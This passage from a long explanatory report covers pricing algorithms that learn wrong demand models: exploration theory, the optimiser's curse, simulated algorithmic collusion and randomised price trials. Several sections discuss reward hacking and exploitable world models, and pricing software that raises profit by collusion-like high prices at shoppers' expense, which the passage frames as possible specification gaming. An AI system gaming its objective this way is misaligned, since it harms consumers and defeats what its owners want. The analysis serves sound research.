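Real sellers must consider many more than two possible demand curves. Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, study a seller who knows only that the demand curve is a straight line. A common method is to fit a line to all past prices and sales, charge the price that looks best, and repeat. According to a 2003 consulting report that Keskin and Zeevi cite, such short-sighted pricing was common in many industries and deliberate price experiments were rare.

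This seller can stop learning even though it re-estimates the slope every time. As its prices settle, they become too similar for it to learn how demand responds to price. Random variation in sales can then leave the estimate stuck at a wrong value. Keskin and Zeevi credit the original proof to Lai and Robbins, who in 1982 studied a problem motivated by medical treatment, and say that den Boer and Zwart extended it to pricing.

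How much the seller can learn depends on how much past prices have varied. Keskin and Zeevi measure this variation by J, the sum of the squared differences between each price and the average price. A simplified calculation shows why the seller must lose some revenue to learn. Near the best price, lost revenue is proportional to the square of the pricing error, so varying prices enough to reach J costs roughly in proportion to J. The squared error in the estimated best price is roughly proportional to 1/J, so charging that price for T periods costs about T/J. Ignoring constants, the total J + T/J is smallest when J equals the square root of T.

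Keskin and Zeevi prove that no pricing method can guarantee a total loss that grows more slowly than √T. They also prove that a seller can come close to this limit if price variation J grows at least in proportion to √t, where t is the number of periods so far, and the total squared departure from the best-looking price grows no faster than √t.

One method that meets both conditions uses two fixed test prices. The seller might charge each in 10 of the first 100 periods but in only 100 of the first 10,000, so the share of periods spent on tests falls from 20 to 2 per cent. Testing in a constant share of periods would make the loss grow in proportion to T, just as it does with no exploration.

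Another method forbids prices too close to the average of past prices. Den Boer and Zwart (2014) call this forbidden range a "taboo interval" in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, and it shrinks as data accumulate. In Keskin and Zeevi's version, the interval after 10,000 periods is a tenth of its initial width. They also simulated versions that explored more or less than the theory recommends. The loss grew roughly as T^0.70 with too much exploration, and as T^0.64 or T^0.80 in two versions with too little.

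A seller loses less by exploring if it has charged one price for so long that it knows demand at that price almost exactly. Only the slope of demand is then uncertain, and charging any other price provides information about it. As long as the familiar price is not the best one, the seller keeps learning while charging close to the best price, and the smallest achievable loss grows only with the logarithm of T. The seller still has to make sure that prices move away from the familiar one. In a simulation, always charging the price that looked best at the time produced a loss that again grew in proportion to T.

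A shop with several related products also has to vary their prices in different combinations. If the prices of tea and coffee always rise together, the shop cannot tell from its records how the price of coffee affects sales of tea.

### The optimiser's curse

Exploration reduces errors in the estimates but never eliminates them, and choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to favor options whose estimates are too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It is closely related to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

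Suppose that ten prices would each earn a shop exactly $1,000 a week. The shop's estimate for each price contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of $50. No single estimate is biased, since each is as likely to be too high as too low. But the shop chooses the price with the highest estimate, and the highest of ten such estimates averages $1,077. The shop still earns $1,000, so on average it earns $77 less than it expected. With 100 prices, the average shortfall rises to about $125, even though each estimate is as accurate as before.

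In Smith and Winkler's example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their values have errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85. This overestimate is smaller when the true values are further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected an error in their simulations. It is also smaller when the estimates share most of their error, as those for neighbouring prices in a demand model often do.

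The shop in this example loses no money, because all the prices are equally good. A shop can lose money, however, when it has measured some prices more precisely than others. Suppose that the usual price earns $1,000 a week and the shop knows this exactly. Ten rarely used prices each earn $950, and the shop's estimate for each again has a standard error of $50. Because these estimates are so imprecise, the chance that at least one of the ten appears to earn more than $1,000 is about 82 per cent, so the shop will probably switch to a worse price.

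Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates before comparing them. Suppose one of the rarely used prices has an estimate of $1,060, and the shop knows from experience that such prices earn $950 on average, with a standard deviation of $25. The adjusted estimate is an average of the two figures, weighted by their precision. The $1,060 estimate gets a weight of 25²/(25² + 50²), or 20 per cent, so the adjusted estimate is $972 and the shop keeps the usual price. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, says that Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the typical range of values from the data on all the options together.

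### Demand models beyond the highest price tried

Errors can be much larger at prices a shop has never charged. Suppose the busy-day shop from the discussion of sales records now chooses between $10 and $12 by tossing a coin, which removes the confounding. It sells an average of 90 units at $10 and 70 at $12, and true average demand at a price of p dollars is 190 − 10p.

A decision tree divides records into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts the average of each group. Here the question might be whether the price is above $11. The tree then predicts 70 sales for prices above $11 and 90 for the rest, which is correct at both prices in the records.

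The group above $11 has no upper limit, so the tree also predicts 70 sales at $50. Predicted revenue there is $3,500, compared with $900 at $10. Above $12, every extra dollar adds $70 to predicted revenue, so an optimiser will always recommend the highest price it is allowed to charge. In reality, the shop would sell nothing at $19 or more.

Random forests and boosted trees combine many trees, but this does not normally solve the problem. Each tree predicts a constant beyond its last split, so the combined prediction is constant too. A straight-line model would correctly recommend $9.50 in this shop, but only because the example assumes that demand follows a straight line.

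No customer was ever offered $50, so the shop's records don't meet the condition that *Convex Surrogate Loss Functions for Contextual Pricing with Transaction Data* calls overlap. The study compared methods for pricing strawberries, using records of 97,295 trips to a grocery chain and simulated purchase decisions. It limited every method to the range of prices in the records.

Boosted-tree demand models often produced poor prices even with enough overlap. The study attributes this to irregular revenue curves, on which an optimiser can get stuck at a minor peak, rather than to extrapolation. Its results are therefore not evidence that tree models have charged absurdly high prices in real shops.

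### Models that rank policies the wrong way round

Some pricing systems plan several weeks ahead, so they must predict how today's price affects later demand. In reinforcement learning, a *world model* predicts how actions change the situation, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the world model is wrong.

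The earlier example of the supermarket with half-price washing powder illustrates exploitation in this sense. Suppose the powder brings in $1,000 a week at a steady price. If the shop holds a sale every other week, it takes $1,600 in the sale week but only $300 in the next, because households have stocked up. The shop's world model does not account for this and predicts $1,000 for the week after a sale. It therefore predicts average revenue of $1,300 a week from alternating sales, when the true average is $950. The model ranks the sales policy above the steady price, even though the policy brings in $50 a week less.

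For the general definition, let J(A) be the total reward expected from policy A, with later rewards counting for less. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

J_model(A) > J_model(B) and J_true(B) > J_true(A).

The main theorem is that almost every imperfect model is exploitable when the set of possible policies is rich enough. The set must include some policy and all small variations on it, such as charging the high price 51 per cent of the time instead of 50. The theorem excludes cases where all policies earn the same reward and cases where the model ranks all policies in their true order.

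The theorem shows that with a rich set of policies, a simplified model that treats two policies as equally good when one is really better must also rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. With a more limited set, a model's only errors might be ties of this kind.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change increases the reward in the model but reduces it in reality, the policies before and after the change form a wrongly ranked pair. If no such change exists for any policy, all policies must have the same ranking in the model as in reality. The result still holds if the system is limited to policies close to the best, or to policies with almost no randomness.

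The theorem does not apply to sellers who care only about immediate revenue, such as the toy shop that settled at $6.67, because immediate revenue does not depend on how the situation changes. A related result about *reward hacking*, first proved by Skalse and colleagues in 2022, covers errors in the reward itself, such as a wrong estimate of the revenue from each price. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives both results from the same theorem.

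The two kinds of error differ when a system chooses from a short, fixed list of policies. With a few exceptions, there is always a simplified reward that never reverses the true ranking of those policies. The paper shows that world models have no such guarantee.

The theorem proves only that a wrongly ranked pair exists. It doesn't show that a system will choose the worse policy, or that the difference will be large. The paper says that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety in practice, and it calculates how far ahead a system can plan without risking a large reversal.

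Suppose that weekly profit is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probabilities of what happens next, and let ε be the largest reversal the seller will accept. The longest safe planning horizon is

½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

If the seller accepts a reversal worth one week's maximum profit, an error of 1 per cent allows a horizon of 11 weeks. To extend this to 101 weeks, the error must fall to 0.01 per cent. The horizon measures how quickly later profits lose importance, not a fixed end date. The seller would also find δ hard to estimate, because it is the largest error over all situations and prices, including ones the seller has never tried.

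### What the remedies cost

The simplest protection is to limit the price. A maximum of $12 would stop the decision tree from recommending $50. But the tree still predicts 90 sales at $10.99, so it would recommend that price, with a predicted revenue of $989. The shop's actual revenue would be about $880, less than it earns at $10. It would be safer to allow only the two prices the shop has tried. With any such limit, though, the shop may never discover a better price outside it. Limits also would not help the toy shop, since $5 and $6.67 would both fall within any reasonable range.

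*Convex Surrogate Loss Functions for Contextual Pricing with Transaction Data* proposes setting prices without first estimating a demand curve. One version penalises prices below those at which similar customers bought, and prices above those at which they refused. It guarantees about 77 per cent of the best possible revenue for a broad class of customer valuations, and earns about 97 per cent when demand is linear. The method still requires overlap and a record of every confounder.

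A system can instead penalise uncertainty. In the shop with ten rarely used prices, subtracting two standard errors reduces an estimate of $1,060 to $960, so the shop keeps its usual price. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes more elaborate versions for systems that plan ahead. Robust methods choose the policy that does best in the worst plausible case, while MOReL treats poorly understood situations as dead ends.

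This caution can prevent a system from learning. If a rarely used price earns $1,050 and the system estimates this accurately, with a standard error of $50, the penalty lowers the estimate to $950. The shop then never charges that price, so it collects no more data on it and continues to reject it. Some reinforcement learning methods instead favour uncertain options to learn about them, which means accepting some bad results.

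A penalty also works only if the system can measure its uncertainty. One common approach is to fit many models and measure how much their predictions differ. Trees trained on the coin-tossing shop's records would all predict about 70 sales at $50, the same as at $12, so this method would not flag the $50 prediction as uncertain.

Deliberately varying the price provides the missing information. If the toy shop alternated between 50 cents above and 50 cents below $6.67, it would lose an average of 25 cents a week. With no random variation in sales, two weeks would reveal the true slope, and moving to $5 would then earn an extra $2.78 every week. Real sales vary randomly, so a real shop would need more tests.

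Varying prices helps only if the software can learn from the results. The toy shop would return to a wrong price if its programmers still fixed the slope at one half. The shape of the demand curve may matter less, since Keskin and Zeevi cite work by Besbes and Zeevi suggesting that assuming a straight line sometimes does little harm even when demand is curved. An airline could also vary its protection levels from flight to flight, but it would misread the results if it still counted every flexible passenger with a discount ticket as someone who would not pay the full fare.

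## Simulated markets: false lessons learned from competitors

The shop and the airline in the previous section had no competitors. When a rival is also changing its prices, a seller's sales depend partly on those prices, which the seller's software may not record. The rival's prices can then mislead the software, just as the busy days in the shop's sales records did. Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets, where researchers know the true demand and can check what each seller's software has learned.

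### Two sellers that ignore each other

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers of similar products. If a seller charges p and its rival charges r, the seller's demand is

0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6r.

A seller that raises its price loses customers, some of them to its rival. The products cost nothing to supply. If each seller chooses its most profitable price given the other's, both charge 0.40 and each earns 0.144 per period. A single owner setting both prices would charge 0.80 and earn 0.192 on each product. Economists call a price supra-competitive when it is above the competitive price, which here is 0.40.

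Each seller picks from 91 prices between 0.10 and 1.00, for 2 million periods. It sees only its own profit, which includes some random noise. Its software is a multi-armed bandit algorithm, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Here each price is a machine. The algorithm, upper confidence bound (UCB), gives every price a score,

average profit at this price so far + √(2 ln t / n),

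where t is the number of periods so far and n is the number of times the seller has charged that price. The software always charges the price with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for prices it has rarely tried, and it shrinks with each trial. The main simulations use a refined version that also allows for how much profits vary and drops prices that are clearly worse than others.

A seller with no competitors would eventually find its best price this way. With a competitor, the profit from a given price shifts whenever the rival changes its price, and the software treats these shifts as random noise.

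Hansen and colleagues ran the market 500 times at each of seven noise levels and examined the last 1,000 periods of each run.

| Random noise in each period's profit | Median price | Runs in which the two prices ended within a cent of each other | Profit as a share of the best possible against the rival's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to ±10 | 0.47 | 3% | 95% |
| up to ±5 | 0.45 | 4% | 96% |
| up to ±2.5 | 0.48 | 7% | 96% |
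| up to ±1 | 0.64 | 25% | 89% |
| up to ±0.4 | 0.70 | 54% | 83% |
| up to ±0.2 | 0.74 | 64% | 81% |
| up to ±0.1 | 0.75 | 69% | 81% |

With heavy noise, prices end up fairly close to the competitive level of 0.40. As the noise falls, they rise most of the way to 0.80, although neither seller's software accounts for the other seller. The results are similar with a different demand formula and with another algorithm of the same type.

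### How the two sellers fall into step

A smaller version of the market shows why less noise leads to higher prices. Suppose the sellers can charge only 0.40 or 0.80 and there is no noise at all. The demand equation gives these profits:

| | Rival charges 0.40 | Rival charges 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 0.40 | 0.144 | 0.240 |
| Seller charges 0.80 | 0 | 0.192 |

The lower price earns more whatever the rival does. But UCB tries every price once before it repeats any, so after two periods both sellers have charged both prices. If they started with the same price, each has recorded a profit of 0.144 at 0.40 and 0.192 at 0.80. If they started with different prices, each has recorded 0.240 at 0.40 and nothing at 0.80. Either way, the two sellers now have identical records and therefore identical scores, so they charge the same price in the third period and every period after.

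From then on, neither seller sees what happens when it undercuts the other. Even if they started with different prices, those first results soon have little effect on the averages. The average profit at 0.80 climbs towards 0.192 and the average at 0.40 falls towards 0.144. Hansen and colleagues prove that in any market of this kind, the share of periods in which the sellers charge the low price shrinks to zero.

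Noise gives the two sellers different records, so their prices stop moving together. A seller then often tries 0.80 while its rival is at 0.40, sells nothing, and learns that the lower price is better.

The sellers can also begin to move their prices together after a noisy start. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2020) varies the noise over time in an online appendix. The median price was 0.48 with constant noise of ±2.5, but 0.74 when noise began at that level and faded. When noise grew over time, the medians stayed between 0.44 and 0.53.

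Random exploration removes the effect almost completely. Hansen and colleagues repeated the simulation with software that charges the price with the highest average profit 99 per cent of the time and a random price otherwise. The median price was 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. Each seller draws its test prices at random, so they are unrelated to the rival's prices, as they were for the shop that chose its price by tossing a coin.

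### A slope of 0.3 instead of 0.9

The false rule follows from the demand equation. If the two prices always move together, r equals p, and the seller's demand becomes

0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6p = 0.48 − 0.3p.

An analyst who records only the seller's own price would therefore estimate a slope of 0.3, a third of the true figure. Under that estimate, revenue at price p is p(0.48 − 0.3p), which is highest at p = 0.48 ÷ (2 × 0.3) = 0.80.

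If the two prices vary independently, the rival's price only raises or lowers the level of demand, so the software estimates the slope correctly even though it ignores the rival. With the rival charging 0.40 on average, the seller's demand is 0.72 − 0.9p, and the best price is 0.72 ÷ (2 × 0.9) = 0.40.

When Hansen and colleagues say that the sellers "overestimate" their own price sensitivity, they are referring to the signed coefficient, which rises from −0.9 to −0.3. The sellers therefore think shoppers are less sensitive to price than they really are.

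The mistake costs each seller the extra profit it could earn by cutting its price alone. Suppose both charge 0.80 and one cuts its price to 0.53. If the rival stays at 0.80, the seller's profit rises by a third, from 0.192 to 0.256, whereas the false line predicts an 11 per cent fall to 0.170. When the software tests a lower price, the rival's software tends to test one at the same time, so the result agrees with the false line. Like the self-confirming price of $6.67 in the toy shop, 0.80 produces exactly the sales that the wrong model predicts.

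The UCB sellers only keep an average for each price and do not fit a line, so Hansen and colleagues call the calculation an "almost correct" intuition. The calculation also treats the link between the two prices as given, although the algorithms themselves create it.

William Cooper, Tito Homem-de-Mello and Anton Kleywegt, who had earlier studied the spiral-down effect in airline booking, reached a related result in 2015 for sellers that do fit a line. As the appendix by Hansen and colleagues describes it, each of two sellers regresses its sales on its own past prices and then charges the price that would suit a monopolist. The outcome depends on what the sellers know in advance:

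- If each seller knows the true slope for its own price and estimates only the level of demand, prices settle at the competitive level.
- If each knows the level and estimates only the slope, they settle at the joint-monopoly level.
- If each has to estimate both, prices can settle above or below the competitive level, depending on where they start.

The equation above explains the first two cases. Suppose both sellers start at 0.80 and know that the slope is 0.9. Each sells 0.24 units and infers that its demand is 0.96 − 0.9p, so it lowers its price to 0.53, then 0.44, then 0.41, approaching 0.40. If the sellers instead know that demand would be 0.48 with both prices at zero, they infer a slope of 0.3 from the same sales and stay at 0.80. Both pieces of knowledge are correct, but only knowing the slope keeps the sellers from learning the false rule.

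Cooper and colleagues' result is hard to apply to a real market, because an outsider cannot tell which parameters each company knows. The amount of noise is easier to observe. Hansen and colleagues looked for its effect in price records for 830 best-selling products on Amazon from 2014 and 2015, using variation in the number of new reviews per day as a rough measure of noise in demand. For the quarter of products with the steadiest demand, the top two sellers' prices moved together more closely and were higher relative to other sellers' prices.

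The correlation between the top two sellers' prices fits the simulations, but common costs could also make prices move together. Hansen and colleagues had no data on costs or sales and did not know what software the sellers used, so they do not attribute the pattern to their mechanism. The data's original collectors had also identified some sellers whose prices appeared to follow competitors' prices automatically. The correlation was weaker when one or both of the top two sellers were in this group.

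### When the rival really does copy

A slope of 0.3 is sometimes correct. In another of Hansen and colleagues' simulations, only one seller used UCB, while the other matched its price immediately. The median price was 0.65 with the most noise and 0.80 with the least. The UCB seller's records again show demand of 0.48 − 0.3p, but this time the line correctly predicts that cutting the price to 0.53 will lower the seller's profit to 0.170, because the rival also drops to 0.53.

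The same price and estimated slope can therefore come from a false belief or an accurate one. In the market with two UCB sellers, prices move together because both algorithms are reacting to similar records, and neither seller would respond directly to a price cut by the other. A seller facing a price-matching rival has learned how the rival's rule works without ever seeing it.

Matching is not necessary for this. Suppose the rival always charges 10 per cent less than the seller, as an invented example in the same market. The luxury hotel's pricing roughly followed a rule of this kind. The seller's demand is then

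0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6 × 0.9p = 0.48 − 0.36p,

and its best price is about 0.67. The rival charges 0.60. The seller earns 0.160 and the rival 0.204, so both do better than the 0.144 they would earn at the competitive price. A rule that sounds aggressive leaves shoppers paying at least 50 per cent more, because it removes the seller's reason to cut prices. The learning software has made no error.

The learned demand line still depends on the rival keeping its pricing rule. If the rival switched to a fixed price of 0.60, the seller's demand would be 0.84 − 0.9p, and its best price would fall to 0.47. Software still using the old line would charge too much. A company can also look for such rules deliberately. The US Federal Trade Commission alleges that Amazon's Project Nessie raised prices where it predicted that competitors would follow.

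### Software that punishes price cuts

The UCB sellers have no record of each other's prices, so they cannot respond to them. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave their sellers this record to test whether the software would learn to collude. Economists count high prices as collusion only if each seller also has a reason not to undercut, because the other would respond in a way that makes the cut unprofitable.

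The sellers use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The software keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation, where the situation is the pair of prices that the sellers charged in the last period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations, so the table has 3,375 entries. After each period, the software changes one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the new situation).

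The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest result gets, and 0.95 is the value of next period's profit relative to this period's. The software picks prices at random at first, then does so less and less often, instead charging the price with the highest estimate.

After several hundred thousand periods or more, most pairs of sellers settled into stable behaviour. The competitive price in this market is about 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price about 1.93. Depending on the learning settings, the sellers earned on average 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a joint monopoly would bring.

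Calvano and colleagues then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, the other seller cut its own price in response by about 13 per cent, to around 1.54. The two prices then rose gradually, usually returning to the old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first seller's long-run profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. After a small cut, both sellers lowered their prices even further before raising them again, which would be unexpected if prices were simply drifting back to their usual level.

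The high prices mostly disappeared when punishment could not work. Sellers that gave much less weight to future profit, valuing next period's at 35 per cent of this period's, obtained only 16 per cent of the extra profit. Rounding the competitive price up to the nearest one on the list could alone produce up to 12 per cent of the extra profit. Sellers with no memory of past prices also made only modest gains.

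These sellers had apparently learned, correctly, that a price cut would lead to a costly response from their rival. If so, their high prices do not result from a spurious rule, although they are just as bad for shoppers.

### Objections to the punishment account

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, dispute this interpretation. They reduced the choice to two prices, competitive and joint-monopoly, which leaves only 256 possible pairs of strategies and allowed them to check every one. In three of these pairs, each strategy is the best response to the other. In one, both sellers always charge the low price. The other two include a punishment:

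- Under "grim trigger", both sellers charge the high price until one cuts, and then charge the low price forever.
- Under "win-stay, lose-shift", both charge the low price after a cut and go back to the high price once they have both charged the low one.

In 1,000 simulations, 41 per cent of pairs learned win-stay, lose-shift and 2 per cent learned grim trigger. Another 4 per cent always charged the low price. The remaining 53 per cent settled on strategies that were not best responses to each other. Yet by the end, both sellers charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time, so a good part of the high pricing must have come from sellers that could have earned more with a different strategy.

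The forced price cut can also give a misleading result. Den Boer and colleagues construct a pair of strategies, for sellers A and B, that passes the test. If A cuts its price, B cuts too, then both return to the high price and A has lost money, which looks like punishment. But A never responds when B cuts, so B could charge the low price forever and earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338. An experimenter who forced only A to cut would not discover this.

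Calvano and colleagues had other evidence from calculating the best response to each seller's final strategy. In one representative set of simulations, each seller's strategy was the best response to the other's in about half of the runs, and in those runs the sellers still obtained 85 per cent of the extra profit. The average loss from imperfect responses was only 0.2 per cent. If neither seller can gain by undercutting, the rival's future behaviour must be making undercutting unprofitable. The results with two prices show that learned punishment does not explain every high price, but not that it was rare with fifteen prices. Den Boer and colleagues accept that it may have been common.

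They also object to the list of 15 prices, which ran from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the joint-monopoly level. Two sellers choosing from it at random would obtain about half of the extra profit without learning anything. On lists centred on the competitive price, random pricing earns 22 to 26 per cent less than competitive pricing. The choice of list matters because the software prices almost at random for a long time, and a seller that values next period's profit at 95 per cent of this period's gets nearly all of its long-run value from the first 165 periods. Any early gain therefore comes from a quirk of the simulator. However, the list does not explain why sellers punish price cuts once they have stopped experimenting.

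Den Boer and colleagues also question whether a company would choose this software. They let Q-learning compete against Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm, and scored profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the joint-monopoly profit. Two patient sellers using Q-learning scored 0.49 each. When one switched to Exp3, it scored 0.62 and the other's score fell to 0.26. Each company would therefore want to switch unless it had reason to expect a different response.

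### Starting values that keep prices high

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, obtained high prices in a market where sellers could not punish each other for undercutting. Two sellers offer identical products that cost 2 to supply, and shoppers buy the cheaper one if it costs no more than 10. The software remembers no past prices and gives no weight to future profit, so competition should push the price down to just above 2.

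In one version, the software updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. Across 100 simulations, prices settled at a median of 8.34 and a low of 5.06. In the other version, the software also calculates what it would have earned at every other price, given what the rival charged. All 100 simulations then reached 2.13, in about 105 periods instead of 4,600.

The sellers in the first version got stuck at 8.34 because they had stopped trying a slightly lower price. When both charge 8.34, they split the market and earn 3.17 each. By charging 10 cents less, one of them could take the whole market and earn 6.24. But its estimate of earnings at that lower price is out of date, because it comes from earlier periods when the rival happened to charge the same or less and the seller won only half the sales or none. As long as 8.34 keeps earning 3.17, nothing prompts the software to try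 the lower price again and correct the estimate.

In their reply, *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) trace much of this result to the starting values. Asker and colleagues had set every initial estimate higher than any profit the seller could make. This is a common way to encourage exploration, since each price the software tries earns less than its estimate, and the software moves on to another. But the exploration ends once the estimates have come down. Calvano and colleagues simulated the same kind of market, with a cost of 1 and a maximum price of 2. With high starting values, sellers without memory again settled on prices well above cost. With neutral starting values and random exploration, they almost always ended at 1.07, the lowest profitable price available.

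A programmer's choice of starting values can therefore decide whether shoppers pay a price close to cost or one much higher. The two groups disagree about how far random exploration solves the problem. When Asker and colleagues combined it with high starting values, prices fell only a little. Calvano and colleagues agree that a mixture gives intermediate results, with lower prices as random exploration plays a larger part. Asker and colleagues had more success when they gave the software one fact from economics, that a seller cannot sell more by raising its price, which let it correct some estimates for prices it had not charged.

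Abada and Lambin (2023) found a similar problem in algorithms that operate batteries. The algorithms quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, which Abada and Lambin attribute more to imperfect exploration than to sophisticated strategy. They suggest that a regulator could intervene while the algorithms are still learning.

None of this rules out learned punishment. When Calvano and colleagues gave their randomly exploring sellers a memory of the last period's prices and made them patient, profits rose to more than 80 per cent of the monopoly level, and the sellers punished price cuts. Asker and colleagues also found prices above the competitive level among patient sellers that updated every estimate, though prices were much lower than when sellers updated only one estimate. They compared these results with markets in which sellers had no memory and concluded that a significant part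 of the price increase had nothing to do with punishment.

### Telling a strategy from a mistake

A high price alone does not show why the software charges it. A researcher with access to the software can remove its memory of the rival's prices, or make it ignore future profit. If prices stay high, the threat of punishment by the rival cannot be the reason. The sellers in Hansen and colleagues' market never had such a memory, so their high prices must be a mistake rather than a response to that threat.

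The two results differ most clearly in how much a seller could gain by changing its behaviour while its rival's stayed fixed. With little noise, Hansen and colleagues' sellers earned 19 per cent less than they could have made against the same rival prices. In the representative simulations of Calvano and colleagues, the corresponding loss was 0.2 per cent.

Forced price changes are more informative if the researcher applies them to each seller in turn, makes some of them permanent and includes price increases. Calvano and colleagues discuss a finding by Epivent and Lambin that the Q-learning sellers cut their prices in response to a rival's price increase, just as they do in response to a decrease. A seller has no obvious reason to punish a rival for becoming more expensive, and Calvano and colleagues call the finding puzzling. It does not settle whether the sellers learned a spurious rule,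 because some textbook strategies, such as grim trigger, also punish any change.

The high price should also persist when the simulation changes. Den Boer and colleagues propose that a convincing demonstration of collusion should use random demand that the sellers do not know in advance, and should not require the sellers to start at the same time. The software should also perform well against reasonable competitors that use different algorithms. Hansen and colleagues' proof would not meet these conditions, since it requires two identical algorithms that start together in a market without noise. Their simulations include noise, but the sellers still start together.

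More advanced software could make either problem better or worse. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network, which can generalise from one situation to others instead of updating one entry at a time. Many such systems use actor-critic methods, which estimate the value of a situation and the best action to take in it. According to Calvano and colleagues, a study by Frick found that actor-critic algorithms learned genuine punishment much faster than Q-learning did, which weakens the objection that collusion takes too long to matter. But Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, in *Collusion by mistake*, found that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit simpler ones that appear to collude. They argue that better software may sometimes lower prices.

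### Higher profits from a wrong model

In the examples from sales records, a spurious rule cost the seller money, but here it can raise both sellers' profits. When both sellers in Hansen and colleagues' simulation charge 0.80, each earns a third more than at the competitive price, although the implied slope is wrong by a factor of three. Shoppers pay twice the competitive price and buy a third less. Someone who judged the software by profit, the usual proxy objective, would conclude that it was working well.

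Whether this counts as specification gaming depends on whether the owners care how their profit is earned. The software has earned them more than competition would have, but if they want profit only by acceptable means, it has raised the proxy in a way they may not accept and probably have not noticed.

Competition law may not help the shoppers. As Calvano and colleagues point out, it usually targets explicit agreements between competitors, and none of these sellers communicated. Den Boer and colleagues object to calling such collusion autonomous, because the way people programmed the software determines the possible outcomes. They recommend that competition authorities learn to recognise the relevant structures in pricing code. This would be easier for software that includes a way to respond to rivals than for the UCB sellers, whose code has no reference to competitors.

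Hansen and colleagues raise the possibility that companies could have a joint interest in remaining "willfully misspecified", knowingly using a model that leaves out their competitors. A seller that corrected its model alone could cut its price from 0.80 to 0.53 and earn a third more for a while. But if its rival then made the same correction and each set its best price in response to the other's, prices would fall to 0.40, and each seller would earn 25 per cent less than when both used the misspecified model.

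## Randomised price tests in real shops

Random exploration kept the simulated sellers from learning a false rule, and a real shop can likewise assign its prices at random. Those prices then cannot depend on holidays, the weather or a manager's hunches, even if nobody recorded these factors.

### What a coin toss corrects

The manager of the busy-day shop charged $12 mostly on busy days, so in the records $12 appeared to earn $336 a day more than $10, when it actually earns $60 a day less. Suppose the manager instead tosses a coin every morning for 100 days to choose between the two prices. Both prices then get roughly the same mix of busy and quiet days, even if nobody can tell which days were busy.

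Such a trial can expose a badly wrong rule long before it can measure the true difference. Revenue varies so much between busy and quiet days that the estimated difference in daily revenue has a standard error of about $66 after 100 days. This is too imprecise to establish that $10 earns $60 more than $12, but precise enough to rule out the false figure of $336 in favour of $12, which is six standard errors from the true difference. The shop would need about 950 days for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the $60 difference, but far fewer if it could identify the busy days and compare the two prices separately on busy and quiet days.

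The shop can also use the results to judge pricing rules it never tried. *Optimal Price Targeting* (Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal, 2021) describes how to do this with inverse probability weighting. The analyst keeps only the observations where the actual price matched the one the rule would have chosen, and gives more weight to matches that were unlikely. With a fair coin, every match is equally likely, so the weights are equal.

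Smith and colleagues applied the method to supermarket records of mayonnaise purchases. The prices were not random, so they had to estimate the probabilities and assume they had accounted for everything that affected both price and demand. They compared many models for choosing a price for each household. Compared with giving every household the same coupon, the machine-learning models' results ranged from a 30.7 per cent loss of profit to a 14.9 per cent gain. A model's accuracy in predicting held-back purchases was almost uncorrelated with the profit from its prices, so a retailer choosing the most accurate model could easily have picked one that lost money.

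### Rue La La and ZipRecruiter

Rue La La sells designer clothes online in sales that typically last two or three days. According to INFORMS's *The Fashionable Side of Analytics*, the company had to price styles it had never sold before, and its records understated demand for earlier styles that had sold out. Ferreira, Lee and Simchi-Levi, in *Analytics for an Online Retailer* (2016), built a tool that estimates those lost sales, predicts demand for new styles with decision trees, and recommends the prices with the highest expected revenue.

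They then tested the tool's recommended price increases in a field experiment. Sales of medium- and high-priced products did not fall, and revenue in the test group rose by about 9.7 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 2.3 to 17.8 per cent. It is fairly clear that the increases raised revenue, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra ran two successive experiments at ZipRecruiter, a recruitment site that charges employers a subscription. According to Smith and colleagues, Dubé and Misra used the first experiment to estimate how demand varied with customers' characteristics. In the second, they tested the resulting personalised prices against a single price for everyone, which guards against the optimiser's curse.

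Dubé and Misra found that replacing the existing price with a better single price would raise profit by 55 per cent, and that personalised prices would add another 19 per cent. Most of the gain came from discovering that the old price was too low, which a company can learn without data on individual customers.

### Reinforcement learning on Tmall

In July 2018, the Chinese company Alibaba began a trial of reinforcement learning on its shopping site Tmall. The trial eventually covered thousands of products. In *Dynamic Pricing on E-Commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) explain that they used revenue per visitor as the reward because total revenue depends mostly on how many people visit a product's page, which can change sharply from day to day. If a front-page link brings ten times the usual number of visitors on a day when the price happens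 to be high, software rewarded for total revenue will attribute the extra revenue to the high price.

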